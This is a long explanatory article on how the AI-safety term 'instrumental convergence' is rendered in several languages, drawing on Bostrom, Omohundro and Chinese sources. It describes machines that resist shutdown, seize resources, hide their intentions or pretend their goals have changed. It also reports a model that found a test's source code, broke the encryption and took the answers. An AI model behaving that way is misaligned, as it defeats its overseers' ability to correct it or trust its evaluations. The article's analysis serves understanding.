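# Instrumental convergence in French, German, Chinese and other languages

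## The English term and what a translation has to carry

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions to reach a goal, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. The thesis matters mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence, because it implies that a machine with a harmless goal could still have reason to prevent its own shutdown or take resources that people need. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, and translators have since rendered the name in Portuguese, German, French, Chinese and other languages. Judging their choices requires a fairly exact understanding of the English phrase, which its two words alone do not provide.

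### Bostrom's definition

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach another goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the difference with motorists, who are going to many different places but almost all have to stop for fuel at some point. For the purposes of a trip, reaching the coast is a final goal and filling the tank is an instrumental one. Someone who doesn't know where any of the cars are going can still predict that almost all of them will stop for fuel.

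Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is also about prediction, and it pairs two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. If that is right, a machine's intelligence reveals very little about its final goal. Bostrom still saw ways to predict its behaviour if its designers had succeeded in giving it a goal they chose, or if it was a copy of a human mind and had inherited human motives. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some steps would help with nearly any final goal, which allows some prediction even when the goal is unknown.

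Bostrom states the thesis in one long sentence, which begins by claiming that "several instrumental values can be identified". "Values" here means things worth having as a means, and elsewhere in the paper Bostrom calls them "instrumental goals". Bostrom calls these values "convergent" in the sense that attaining them would raise the agent's chances of reaching its goal for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The adjective therefore describes the instrumental values rather than the agents, and means that the values are broadly useful.

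Up to this point the sentence concerns only what would help an agent. In the last clause, Bostrom infers how agents will behave, saying that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". This inference depends on intelligence, since an agent will take a useful step deliberately only if it recognises that the step is useful, and Bostrom expects such recognition to become more likely as intelligence rises. In a 2014 essay on the website of the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), the philosopher John Danaher quotes a version from Bostrom's later book in which the clause ends with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". Danaher also adds "or goals" in brackets after "values", which suggests that the noun needed explaining even for English readers.

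Bostrom gives five examples. The first is self-preservation. If an agent's goal lies in the future, an agent that still exists then can work towards it, so it has a reason to keep existing even if it doesn't value its own survival. Another is goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged, because an agent that acquires new goals tomorrow will probably stop working towards the ones it has today. There are exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt honouring agreements as a new final goal if others could verify the change and would then trade with it. Danaher finds this odd, and thinks such an agent would more plausibly keep its old goals and pretend to have changed them.

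Cognitive enhancement is useful because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, though an agent with access to good advice may have little need of it. Bostrom gives the comic example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Technological perfection is the search for more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values, and its benefits must be weighed against the effort of obtaining and learning the technology. The last example, resource acquisition, is useful because matter, energy and computing power serve almost any goal. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking its count, if doing so required no sacrifice that mattered to it. An agent that cannot expand easily, or whose rivals already hold everything within reach, may find further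 acquisition not worth the effort.

### Two machines that both need computers

The standard examples are a machine trying to prove a theorem and a machine making paperclips. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, take the story from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* extends the scenario to the whole solar system and attributes it only "possibly" to Minsky. The hypothesis is no longer open. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof on 20 November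 2026. The example works equally well with any other hard theorem.

The paperclip example comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), which imagines a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. This goal has nothing to do with prime numbers, but more computers would help the machine design better factories and plan its supply of metal, just as they would help the theorem prover check more candidate proofs in a day. Both machines therefore have reason to acquire computers, but only as a means to their goals. The prover would have no use for its computers after finishing the proof, and the paperclip maker would melt its own down once the metal was more useful as paperclips.

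Benson-Tilsen and Soares put this into mathematics. Their model divides the universe into *n* regions, each in some state *s*, and equips the agent with a utility function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes. The total score is the sum of the scores for the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is constant, meaning that nothing that happens there changes the score. Anything the agent does there is purely instrumental, because the only possible benefit is resources for use elsewhere. In the model, extra resources can widen the agent's choice of actions but never narrow it, so the agent will tend to collect them unless its utility function contains a specific reason not to. A warehouse of idle computers could be such a region for both the theorem prover and the paperclip maker, whose scoring rules have nothing else in common.

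The two machines would not necessarily work together, since their shared instrumental goal makes them rivals if there is only one warehouse. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model, agents trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than they could get by force or other means. The paper also cites Waser, who disagreed, arguing that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals too, and that intelligent systems must therefore become ethical. But even a theorem prover that cooperated for this reason would do so for the sake of its proof, without coming to care about paperclips.

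### From "drives" to "convergence"

The idea is older than its present name. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described it in a paper published in conference proceedings in February 2008, and called the shared tendencies "drives". Omohundro (2007) explains in the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* that the word refers to "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro also used the verb "converge" in a talk of March 2008 (transcript published in 2009 as *AGI-08 Talk*), but applied it to the design of the systems. Omohundro said that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will "converge on a particular architecture", because learning and self-improvement push each one towards economic rationality. Their final goals can still differ, since Omohundro expects most systems to protect the goals they have.

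Bostrom granted in a footnote that "drive" is short and evocative, but objected that it suggests instrumental goals work on a machine as psychological drives work on people, through a felt tug that willpower can sometimes resist. Bostrom's counterexample is filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with many other goals, but people wouldn't normally be said to have a drive to do it.

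Omohundro (2013) kept the word "drive" in *Rational agents have universal drives* despite Bostrom's objection. He likened these tendencies to human or animal drives because a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. The comparison concerns persistence and does not require feeling, so Bostrom's objection does not apply to Omohundro's definition. It does apply to what readers may infer from the word without the definition, such as readers who meet a translated term in a headline.

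In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) rejected both "drives" and "instrumental goals" and proposed "unintended instrumental actions". He argued that an agent that maximises a utility function has only one goal, the highest expected utility, and that gathering resources is something it does on the way to that goal. However, "unintended" brings in the designers' point of view, and the new name omits the claim that different goals lead to the same behaviour. By 2026, "instrumental convergence" referred to observed behaviour of AI agents as well as to the thesis. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko's *Instrumental Choices* (2026), for example, uses "IC behaviour" for a type of action, whatever its cause.

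### Two ambiguous words

Bostrom's term avoids the psychological connotations of "drive", but both of its words have several senses. In philosophy, "instrumental" means serving as a means to an end. In everyday English, it more often describes music without singing. Because the word comes from "instrument", a tool, a newcomer could think the phrase is about tools or devices that become more alike.

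"Convergence" is harder to translate because it also has a technical sense. In mathematics a sequence converges when it gets ever closer to a limit, and computer scientists use the word for a calculation that has settled down. This sense can appear in the same paper as the AI one. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tests models for instrumental convergence and also reports a statistical procedure's "iterations to convergence". Read in the technical sense, the term would suggest, mostly wrongly, that agents become steadily more similar over time. The reading has some basis, since GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style entry from the forum LessWrong, observes that strategies coincide more closely as agents become more capable, just as two very strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a position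 with the same move.

In biology, convergent evolution occurs when unrelated lineages separately evolve the same trait. Danaher uses it to explain Bostrom's thesis, together with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of a "good trick", such as eyesight, which has evolved repeatedly because it helps in nearly every environment. Of the familiar senses of convergence, this is the closest to Bostrom's. Danaher notes that the fit is imperfect, because evolution has one overarching goal in many environments, while Bostrom's agents may differ in both their environments and their goals. Finally, people and parties converge when they come together, on a town square or on a compromise. A reader with this sense in mind could expect the theorem prover and the paperclip maker to become allies.

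A translator also has to decide whether to specify what converges. The term "instrumental convergence" leaves this out, while "convergent instrumental goals", a phrase that Benson-Tilsen and Soares use, makes clear that it is goals.

### A test for translations

A good translation, either by itself or with its accompanying explanation, should convey five things drawn from the definition, the example and the dispute over names.

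1. The goals in question are means, not ends. GreaterWrong points out that a paperclip maker which also valued resources for themselves might hold on to them instead of turning them into paperclips.
2. The agents arrive at these goals independently and from different ends. They need no contact with one another and no common origin.
3. It is goals that converge, not agents or tools. English allows the statement that agents converge *on* a goal, and Danaher writes it that way, but they do not converge with each other.
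4. The thesis describes a tendency, not a law. GreaterWrong's informal threshold is that a strategy should look best for at least 90% of possible utility functions, and an agent told to make paperclips without superconductors is an obvious exception to any general preference for superconductors. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) has instrumental goals that "will often coincide", and likewise lists exceptions.
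5. Nothing in the thesis implies an instinct or an emotion. People on an aeroplane have bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere, as GreaterWrong remarks, and not out of a separate urge to buy tickets. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, makes the same point about present-day AI agents, whose self-preserving behaviour Chin attributes to goal-directed activity and not to survival instincts.

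The English names vary in how well they meet this test. "Basic AI drives" encourages the reading that the fifth point excludes, and doesn't indicate that the agents have different final goals. "Unintended instrumental actions" conveys means and implies no emotion, but doesn't convey convergence. "Instrumental convergence" conveys means and independent arrival if the reader takes each word in the right sense, but it doesn't specify what converges or how reliably. A translation with the same gaps is no worse than the original. It is worse if its words rule out the right sense, or if they suggest a wrong sense that is only possible in the English.

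## Portuguese, German and French: from Bostrom's translators to today's explainers

Portuguese speakers may have been the first to get Bostrom's argument in their own language. A Brazilian website, IERFH, hosts a translation of the 2012 paper under the title *A Vontade Superinteligente. Motivação e Racionalidade Instrumental em Agentes Artificiais Avançados*. The catalogue entry and the file name of the copy that Bostrom links to from the English paper both date the translation to 2012, though they may just repeat the year of the original. Bostrom's link leads to a web archive copy saved in February 2020, so the translation existed by then.

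### Portuguese

The Portuguese title follows the English word for word, but "vontade" has a broader meaning than "will". It is the usual philosophical term for the will, and in everyday speech it also means a desire or an urge. To be "com vontade de comer chocolate" is to feel like eating chocolate. A reader could therefore open the paper expecting a machine with appetites, an idea Bostrom spends the first pages arguing against. He gives the example of a motorist who complains, "My car really didn't want to start this morning". He also borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the bug-eyed monster on old science fiction covers that carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a separate evolutionary history would share human tastes.

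The Portuguese term is "convergência instrumental", a literal translation. "Instrumental" has the same musical sense as in English, but Brazilians also know it from "inglês instrumental", the usual name for courses that teach just enough English to read technical texts. Students take these courses as a means to something else, so the phrase gives Brazilian readers a familiar example of Bostrom's sense of the word. However, "instrumental" is also a noun for a set of equipment, such as a surgeon's, and "convergência digital" refers to the merging of telephones, televisions and computers. A reader who combined these could take "convergência instrumental" to mean that devices are merging.

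A paraphrase from the paper's abstract avoids that. Bostrom writes there that agents with many different final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". In Portuguese this gives "objetivos intermediários semelhantes", which makes clear that the agents have goals in common. But "intermediate" differs slightly from "instrumental", because it suggests a stage that the agent passes and leaves behind, whereas a machine has reason to stay in operation for as long as it is working towards its goal. The Portuguese phrase also omits the surprising half of the thesis, that the final goals differ.

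Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reached Brazil later than the paper. *A superinteligência de Bostrom* (Quaresma, 2018) reviewed the DarkSide Books edition the year it came out. That edition's subtitle adds "para um novo mundo" ("for a new world") to the English "Paths, Dangers, Strategies".

### German

Suhrkamp published the book in German as *Superintelligenz* in 2014. German has two adjectives for the English "instrumental". "Instrumental" is used chiefly for music, while "instrumentell" means serving as a means, or working with instruments, as in the "instrumentelle Analytik" of a chemistry laboratory. The literal translation "instrumentelle Konvergenz" therefore avoids the musical misreading that the English term allows, but it can still be misread as referring to equipment.

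"Instrumentell" also has an association that the English word has mainly for specialists. Max Horkheimer, a leading philosopher of the Frankfurt School of social criticism, attacked "instrumentelle Vernunft" (instrumental reason), by which he meant reason that only chooses efficient means and no longer asks whether the ends are worth pursuing. The phrase became well known through the title of a 1967 book, *Zur Kritik der instrumentellen Vernunft*, which includes the German version of *Eclipse of Reason*, a work Horkheimer had published in English twenty years earlier.

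The echo fits Bostrom's argument well, because by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, which is close to what Horkheimer criticised. Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think it also requires sensible ends. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays, and so would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says such a man could still be an excellent planner. A German reader who knows Horkheimer will find this separation of planning from good judgement familiar, and will probably accept the orthogonality thesis more readily.

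However, the echo of Horkheimer also makes the term sound critical. He was criticizing modern society, so a reader who remembers him could take "instrumentelle Konvergenz" for a complaint about engineers or capitalism, and might expect the problem to disappear as machines become wiser. Bostrom's paper implies the opposite, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice which intermediate goals would serve it. Max Weber's older word "zweckrational", which English translators render as "instrumentally rational", sounds less critical. But it is built on "Zweck" (end), and "zweckrationale Konvergenz" would sound as if the agents were converging on purpose.

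"Konvergenz" is a scholarly word in German. Mathematicians and biologists use it as their English-speaking colleagues do, and newspaper readers know it from the "Konvergenzkriterien", the limits on inflation and public debt that a country has to meet before it adopts the euro. Countries that meet these criteria have agreed to become more alike, so the word could wrongly suggest that the theorem prover and the paperclip maker have become more alike or made an agreement. The English word can mislead in the same way, so the calque is no worse than the original here.

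In German, "ähnliche Zwischenziele" ("similar intermediate goals") is a better paraphrase of "common intermediate goals" than the more obvious "gemeinsame Zwischenziele". "Gemeinsam" means "together" as well as "in common", and people with "gemeinsame Ziele" are usually working together. German also has everyday expressions for a means to an end ("Mittel zum Zweck") and an end in itself ("Selbstzweck"), so an explainer can write without a footnote that computers are a "Mittel zum Zweck" for the paperclip maker and never a "Selbstzweck".

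### French

Dunod published the French edition, *Superintelligence*, in 2017. French has one adjective, "instrumental", for both music without singing and anything that serves as a means, so the calque "convergence instrumentale" is as ambiguous as the English. The related noun makes the second meaning somewhat clearer, because French speakers regularly use "instrument" for things that make no sound. There is an example in the newsletter of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French think tank that works on preventing major AI risks. *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* (2026) quotes a Chinese defence ministry spokesman who warned against using AI "comme un instrument" to violate other countries' sovereignty, and the English version below it has "as a tool".

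The standard example also has a musical double meaning in French. A paperclip is a "trombone", after its shape, so Bostrom's machine runs an "usine à trombones", which could also mean a factory for brass instruments. Human Coders' *Un trombone. Deux trombones. Trois trombones..?*, a page on a site that shares news for programmers, presents a French video with thanks to CeSIA. Out of context, its title could be read as counting instruments. A newcomer who met "convergence instrumentale" and "trombones" in the same paragraph might briefly think the subject was music. The confusion would probably not last, because the musical reading makes no sense once the machine starts using up the planet. The German "Büroklammer" and the Brazilian "clipe" don't cause this confusion.

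The noun "convergence" is the more serious problem, because its misleading sense is plausible. French trade unionists and activists call for a "convergence des luttes", a convergence of struggles, when they want strikers, students and environmental campaigners to join forces. As in the thesis, the groups start from different causes, but they choose to converge so that they can act together. A reader who knows the slogan could picture Bostrom's machines forming a common front against humanity. The thesis doesn't imply this, and the machines could just as well be rivals.

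The paraphrase "objectifs intermédiaires communs" makes this worse, because "un objectif commun" is a goal shared by a team or coalition. "Objectifs intermédiaires semblables" ("similar intermediate goals") is safer. To explain the word "instrumentale", a French writer can also use the proverb "qui veut la fin veut les moyens" ("whoever wants the end wants the means"). It expresses the step from a final goal to an instrumental one without invoking instinct or emotion. It doesn't convey that different ends can lead to the same means, so it can accompany the term but not replace it.

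### "Trieb", "Antrieb" and "pulsion"

Omohundro's rival term, "drive", is harder to translate than Bostrom's because in English it can describe a motor as well as a mind. A German translator has to choose between these senses. "Trieb" is Freud's word, as in "Todestrieb" (death drive), and French psychoanalysts translate it as "pulsion". Either word would lose the mechanical sense and keep the psychological one, which Bostrom objected to. His tax return example sounds comic in German because the language allows the compound "Steuererklärungstrieb" (a drive to file tax returns), but nobody would say that people have one.

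"Antrieb" is closer to Omohundro's meaning. An electric car has an "Elektroantrieb", and the word can also refer to a person's motivation without implying anything unconscious. But the idiom "aus eigenem Antrieb", "of one's own accord", could suggest a machine that acts on a whim. Omohundro uses the word "tendencies" in his definition, and the plain equivalents "Tendenz", "tendance" and "tendência" would avoid both problems, though they would be less memorable.

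"Trieb" could mislead readers most when the subject is self-preservation, because "Selbsterhaltungstrieb" is the ordinary German word for the instinct of self-preservation. A translator could use it without noticing that it reverses the argument, which does not depend on a wish to survive. "Selbsterhaltung", without "-trieb", avoids the problem. Bostrom adds that software may have little reason to preserve any particular self. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine loses nothing important when one copy disappears, as long as another keeps working towards the same goal. Keeping the goal unchanged is then more fundamental than preserving the body, so animal instinct is a poor guide to how such a program would behave.

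### An objection in Italian

Some critics think no choice of words would help, because the thesis itself treats machines as people. Calisi (2020) makes this case in *Superintelligenze digitali*, an Italian-language article in the Brazilian journal *Conjectura*. He argues that Bostrom merely transfers human characteristics to machines and assumes that the two do not differ in any way that matters. Calisi observes that Bostrom warns readers against anthropomorphism and then describes a machine that acts much like an evil genius, hiding its intentions, pretending to be docile and attacking when it is strong enough. Calisi also asks where the machine's own goals would come from. In his view, every artificial system follows instructions from people, so it would at some point have to free itself from them, and Bostrom never explains how.

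Bostrom's paper answers most of this. A program that keeps exactly the goal its designers gave it, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, already has reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes, so the thesis doesn't require a machine that frees itself from its instructions. Similar conduct also doesn't prove similar motives. The thesis predicts that agents with nothing else in common will sometimes behave alike, as when a burglar and a paperclip machine may both gain from concealment.

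Calisi also claims that Bostrom's two theses contradict each other. This seems to come from Calisi's summary of the orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence and "le motivazioni" ("motivations") are independent variables. If motivations include instrumental goals, the theses do conflict, because the convergence thesis says that intelligent agents tend to share some of those goals. Bostrom's formal statement of the orthogonality thesis avoids the contradiction by mentioning only final goals, although Bostrom also writes more loosely of intelligence and motivation as two orthogonal axes. A translator can prevent the mistake by using "final goal" every time.

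In Italian, Calisi calls the thesis "la tesi della convergenza strumentale". "Strumentale" has an extra sense in Italian politics, where a "polemica strumentale" is a quarrel that somebody starts for an ulterior motive, but his explanation makes clear that the intermediate goals are means, and that they are alike while the final goals differ. He writes that agents with the most diverse final goals "saranno comunque portati a perseguire obiettivi intermedi simili" ("will in any case be led to pursue similar intermediate goals"), because these help with most final goals. A little later he describes the intermediate goals as "comuni a obiettivi finali diversi" ("common to different final goals"). Since "common" describes how the goals are related, not the agents, the phrase doesn't suggest an alliance.

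The explanation weakens the sense of a tendency, because "in any case" is stronger than the "likely" in Bostrom's formal statement. The English paper is not consistent either, since its abstract uses "will". Calisi also introduces the examples as a "necessità" (need) to acquire resources or improve one's thinking, and explains self-preservation as keeping one's internal organisation intact, which sounds like a description of an organism. The human or animal associations of these phrases come more from the summary than from Bostrom.

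Calisi also makes an objection that doesn't depend on wording, which is that a machine can't find new means at all. He accepts that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, improved by playing against itself, but he attributes this to the game's closed rules and holds that no artificial system can solve a problem for which no procedure exists yet. If he were right, machines would rarely discover the intermediate goals that Bostrom predicts. Later developments have weakened his claim. According to Williams, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 after working with Claude, which is hard to reconcile with Calisi's view.

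### A machine translation and a newsletter

Language models now do some of the translating. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a sample safety policy for AI companies to adapt, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. According to a note in the French version, *Exemple de Cadre de Sécurité et de Sûreté (Projet)*, a large language model translated it from English and it may contain errors. The English version defines loss of control partly as models that "pursue unintended objectives", meaning objectives that their developers did not intend. The French version translates this phrase, which bears on whose intentions matter, as "objectifs non intentionnels".

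French lawyers use "non intentionnel" for offences committed without intent, so the adjective normally describes the state of mind of whoever acts. "Objectifs non intentionnels" could therefore suggest goals that the model has without meaning to, which is a strange idea and more reassuring than goals its developers did not want. Elsewhere the same document describes models that deliberately hide their goals. "Objectifs non voulus par les développeurs" ("goals not wanted by the developers") would have been longer but clear.

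The translation handles the more technical expression well. METR says a deceptive model could, among other things, "develop and pursue instrumental goals" without telling its operators, and the French version translates "instrumental goals" as "objectifs instrumentaux". Neither version explains the term, but the noun "objectifs" rules out a musical reading and makes clear that the goals are instrumental, while "convergence instrumentale" leaves unclear what is instrumental. These phrases come from a single document whose English text METR revised in August 2025, so they are weak evidence about how well current models translate.

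CeSIA's newsletter uses neither expression. It refers instead to "perte de contrôle" (loss of control), and one of its news items describes a machine finding an unexpected means to an end. According to Anthropic, whose report CeSIA summarises, the model Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it was being tested, found the test's source code online, worked out how to get round the encryption and took the answers. The French verbs are as plain as the English ones, and none implies a will or an urge. The item also counts against Calisi's demand that the machine have goals of its own, because the model was still trying to do well on a test that people had set. But it illustrates only the "instrumental" half of the term. To illustrate "convergence", models with quite different tasks would have to arrive at the same kind of step. A writer making that point in French would need either the calque, which also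 brings to mind marching strikers, or a sentence or two of explanation.

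## Chinese: 工具性趋同 and its rivals

French, German and Portuguese translators could keep "instrumental" and "convergence" almost letter for letter, because all four languages took the words from Latin. A Chinese translator has to find a Chinese word for each, which means deciding what each one means in this phrase. The most literal version is 工具性趋同 (gōngjùxìng qūtóng), whose four parts translate back roughly as "tool-like tending towards the same".

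| Part | Pinyin | Meaning | A familiar word that contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 工具 | gōngjù | tool | 工具书 (gōngjùshū, "tool book"), a reference book |
| 性 | xìng | -ness, or "of the nature of" | 可能性 (kěnéngxìng), possibility |
| 趋 | qū | tend towards | 趋势 (qūshì), trend |
| 同 | tóng | same | 同学 (tóngxué, "same study"), classmate |

The musical misreading doesn't arise in Chinese, where a musical instrument is a 乐器 (yuèqì), not a 工具. A paperclip is a 回形针 (huíxíngzhēn), a pin shaped like the character 回, whereas the French word, "trombone", also means the musical instrument. 工具性趋同 also has an advantage over the English term, because 趋 expresses a tendency and "convergence" doesn't. Like the English, it leaves out what becomes the same.

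### 工具: a means, a device or the AI itself

工具 most plainly means a tool, such as a hammer or a piece of software, but Chinese speakers also use it for other things that serve as a means. In internet slang, a 工具人 (gōngjùrén, "tool person") is someone others keep around only because he is useful. China's curriculum standards describe Chinese as a school subject that unites 工具性, its practical use, with 人文性 (rénwénxìng), its humanistic side, so teachers know 工具性 in a sense close to Bostrom's.

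Readers trained in social theory know a more precise model, 工具理性 (gōngjù lǐxìng, "tool reason"), the established Chinese term for Max Weber's instrumental rationality. Weber meant action in which a person weighs means, ends and side effects. He contrasted it with value rationality, 价值理性 (jiàzhí lǐxìng, "value reason"), in which a person does what they consider right in itself, whatever the consequences. The Chinese term for instrumental rationality contains the word for a tool, where Weber's own "zweckrational" has the word for an end. This fits the "instrumental" in Bostrom's phrase, and someone who knows 工具理性 will probably understand 工具性 as "serving as a means" without an explanation.

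The same Chinese term also translates Horkheimer's "instrumentelle Vernunft", so it covers both Weber's fairly neutral concept and Horkheimer's attack on modern society. Chinese essayists often complain that 工具理性 has crowded out 价值理性. A reader with that complaint in mind could take 工具性趋同 to mean that people now all calculate in the same way.

Readers without this background may make a different mistake, because the noun before 趋同 often names the things that become alike. 经济趋同 (jīngjì qūtóng) means that economies become alike, and 文化趋同 (wénhuà qūtóng) that cultures do. By the same pattern, 工具趋同, the form without 性, looks like "tools becoming alike". Because Chinese verbs have no endings, it could even be a whole sentence, "tools are becoming alike". Adding 性 turns "tool" into a quality, which makes this reading less likely but doesn't exclude it.

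The tool could also be the AI itself. *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (Yang, 杨, 2025), a philosophical article on whether AI develops continuously, describes a technological break in which AI changes from a 工具 into a 智能体 (zhìnéngtǐ, "intelligent entity"), a standard Chinese word for an agent. *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (Zhang, 张, 2026), a news article on AI systems that design their own successors, calls AI "in essence still a tool". Readers used to this vocabulary could think that 工具性趋同 means AI products are becoming alike, or that AIs are settling into their role as tools. The second reading is almost the reverse of what the thesis describes.

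### 趋同 and 收敛

Chinese has two words for "convergence". Biologists call convergent evolution 趋同进化 (qūtóng jìnhuà). Mathematicians use 收敛 (shōuliǎn) for a sequence that approaches a limit, and machine-learning engineers use it when a model's training stabilizes. A translator who preferred the mathematical word would write 工具性收敛 (gōngjùxìng shōuliǎn).

趋同 fits Bostrom's meaning better because it is the word used for convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same useful trait from different starting points. In his thesis, agents with different final goals similarly arrive at the same useful instrumental goals. 收敛 describes a single mathematical sequence, so it doesn't convey that there are several agents with different goals. Using 趋同 for the thesis and 收敛 for calculations also distinguishes two senses of the English word "convergence".

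The everyday meaning of 收敛 is a more serious problem. Its characters mean "gather in" and "hold back", and 收敛一点 (shōuliǎn yìdiǎn), said to a rowdy guest, means "tone it down". A reader with no mathematical training could therefore take 工具性收敛 as a reassuring claim that machines become more restrained when people use them as tools, when the thesis predicts that they will tend to acquire more resources.

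趋同 has misleading associations too. Chinese accountants use it for regulators' deliberate efforts to bring national accounting standards closer to international ones. It also describes a process, so, like "convergence", it could suggest that the theorem prover and the paperclip maker grow more alike over time.

Actual usage doesn't always follow this contrast. Zhang writes that the technology for AI to improve itself 尚未收敛 (shàngwèi shōuliǎn, "has not yet converged"), as different teams are following different routes, some concentrating on the model and others on the software around it. Here 收敛 would mean separate teams ending up with the same approach, which is close to Bostrom's sense, although these teams share an aim and his agents need not. Zhang also describes the goals of self-improving agents as nearly infinite and 发散 (fāsàn, "divergent"), the mathematical opposite of 收敛. A writer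 could use the pair to explain the thesis to engineers by saying that final goals 发散 while instrumental goals 收敛. Engineers would probably understand 工具性收敛 easily, so the case against it is strongest for a general audience.

### Who uses which form

The Chinese Wikipedia article is titled *工具趋同*, which omits the 性 in 工具性趋同. Several of its references list 3 March 2023 as the access date, which suggests that editors wrote much of it around then. Texts from 2023 can't show who coined either form, because CITIC published Bostrom's book in mainland China as 《超级智能》 (Chāojí zhìnéng, "Superintelligence") in 2015, and its translators had to put the term into Chinese.

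The full form appears in August of that year in Xiong (2023), *大语言模型对齐*, a conference paper on aligning large language models with human values, which mentions the "工具性趋同" 论点 together with orthogonality, 正交性 (zhèngjiāoxìng). The added word 论点 (lùndiǎn) means "thesis" or "argument" and shows that the phrase names a claim people can dispute. In the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong, the term would be 工具性趨同, in which only 趋 is written differently. The alternative would also remain, written 收斂.

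A related term, 权力寻求 (quánlì xúnqiú, "power-seeking"), describes the danger more directly. *对齐的理论、技术与评估* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese overview by members of the Peking University team that wrote a long English survey of alignment, warns of this behaviour. The term is easy to understand, but it covers only one kind of instrumental goal and doesn't indicate that many different final goals lead to power-seeking. The overview says such behaviour may appear when a system starts to pursue goals that conflict with its designers' goals, but on Bostrom's account a harmless goal that the designers chose could be enough. In one place the overview has 权利寻求 instead, which sounds identical but means "seeking rights" and is apparently a typing error.

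Ji and colleagues also use 工具 in its "means" sense when they describe the psychologist Milton Rokeach's 1973 list of 36 human values, 18 of them "terminal" and 18 "instrumental". They call the instrumental ones 工具价值观 (gōngjù jiàzhíguān) and explain them as the 手段 (shǒuduàn, "means") of achieving desired goals. 手段 is a good one-word explanation of 工具, though it can sound slightly shady, as in 不择手段 (bù zé shǒuduàn, "by fair means or foul"). 价值观 would be a poor translation of "values" in Bostrom's "instrumental values", because it refers to somebody's outlook on what matters in life. Computers can have 价值 (jiàzhí, "value") for a theorem prover without being part of any such outlook.

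In *Instrumental Convergence*, an English post with a link to a Chinese version, Xudong Pan writes that AIs with different final goals tend to pursue "common instrumental values". A translator would also have to choose a word for "common". The obvious one is 共同 (gòngtóng), but like the French "commun" it can also mean "joint", as in 共同努力 (gòngtóng nǔlì, "joint efforts"). Wikipedia uses 相似 (xiāngsì, "similar"), which doesn't suggest that the AIs are working together.

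### How Chinese Wikipedia explains the term

Wikipedia defines 工具趋同 as a tendency to pursue similar secondary goals, which may appear when intelligent individuals pursue different final goals. This conveys most of the thesis, including its uncertainty. The word for "secondary", 次要 (cìyào), is a weak choice because it also means "of minor importance", and such a goal could lead a machine to use up the Earth. The article later explains instrumental goals more clearly as 中间手段 (zhōngjiān shǒuduàn, "intermediate means").

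In the sentence after the definition, agents may pursue instrumental goals endlessly "yet can never truly reach the final goal". This makes a condition for the endless pursuit sound like its result. An agent has reason to continue endlessly if its final goal can never be fully satisfied, as with making as many paperclips as possible. The Chinese sentence could instead suggest that collecting resources prevents the agent from reaching its final goal, or even replaces that goal.

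The article then describes the theorem prover and the paperclip maker, and calls them a case of 工具趋同 because they may cause similar catastrophes despite having different final goals. But the term refers to similar instrumental goals, not similar outcomes. If one machine ruined the planet by mining it for metal and the other by accidentally leaking poison, the outcomes would be alike without any instrumental convergence. Two machines that each bought a few spare computers to help achieve different final goals would be an example, even if nobody was harmed.

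A better illustration comes later in the same article, which describes the 妄想盒 (wàngxiǎng hé, "delusion box") that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proposed in 2011. An agent with such a box can alter its own inputs so that it always appears to earn the highest possible reward. It then has no reason to care about the outside world unless something could destroy it, in which case it would do everything it could to survive. Unlike the other two machines, this agent isn't trying to make or prove anything, but it has the same reason to stay in operation.

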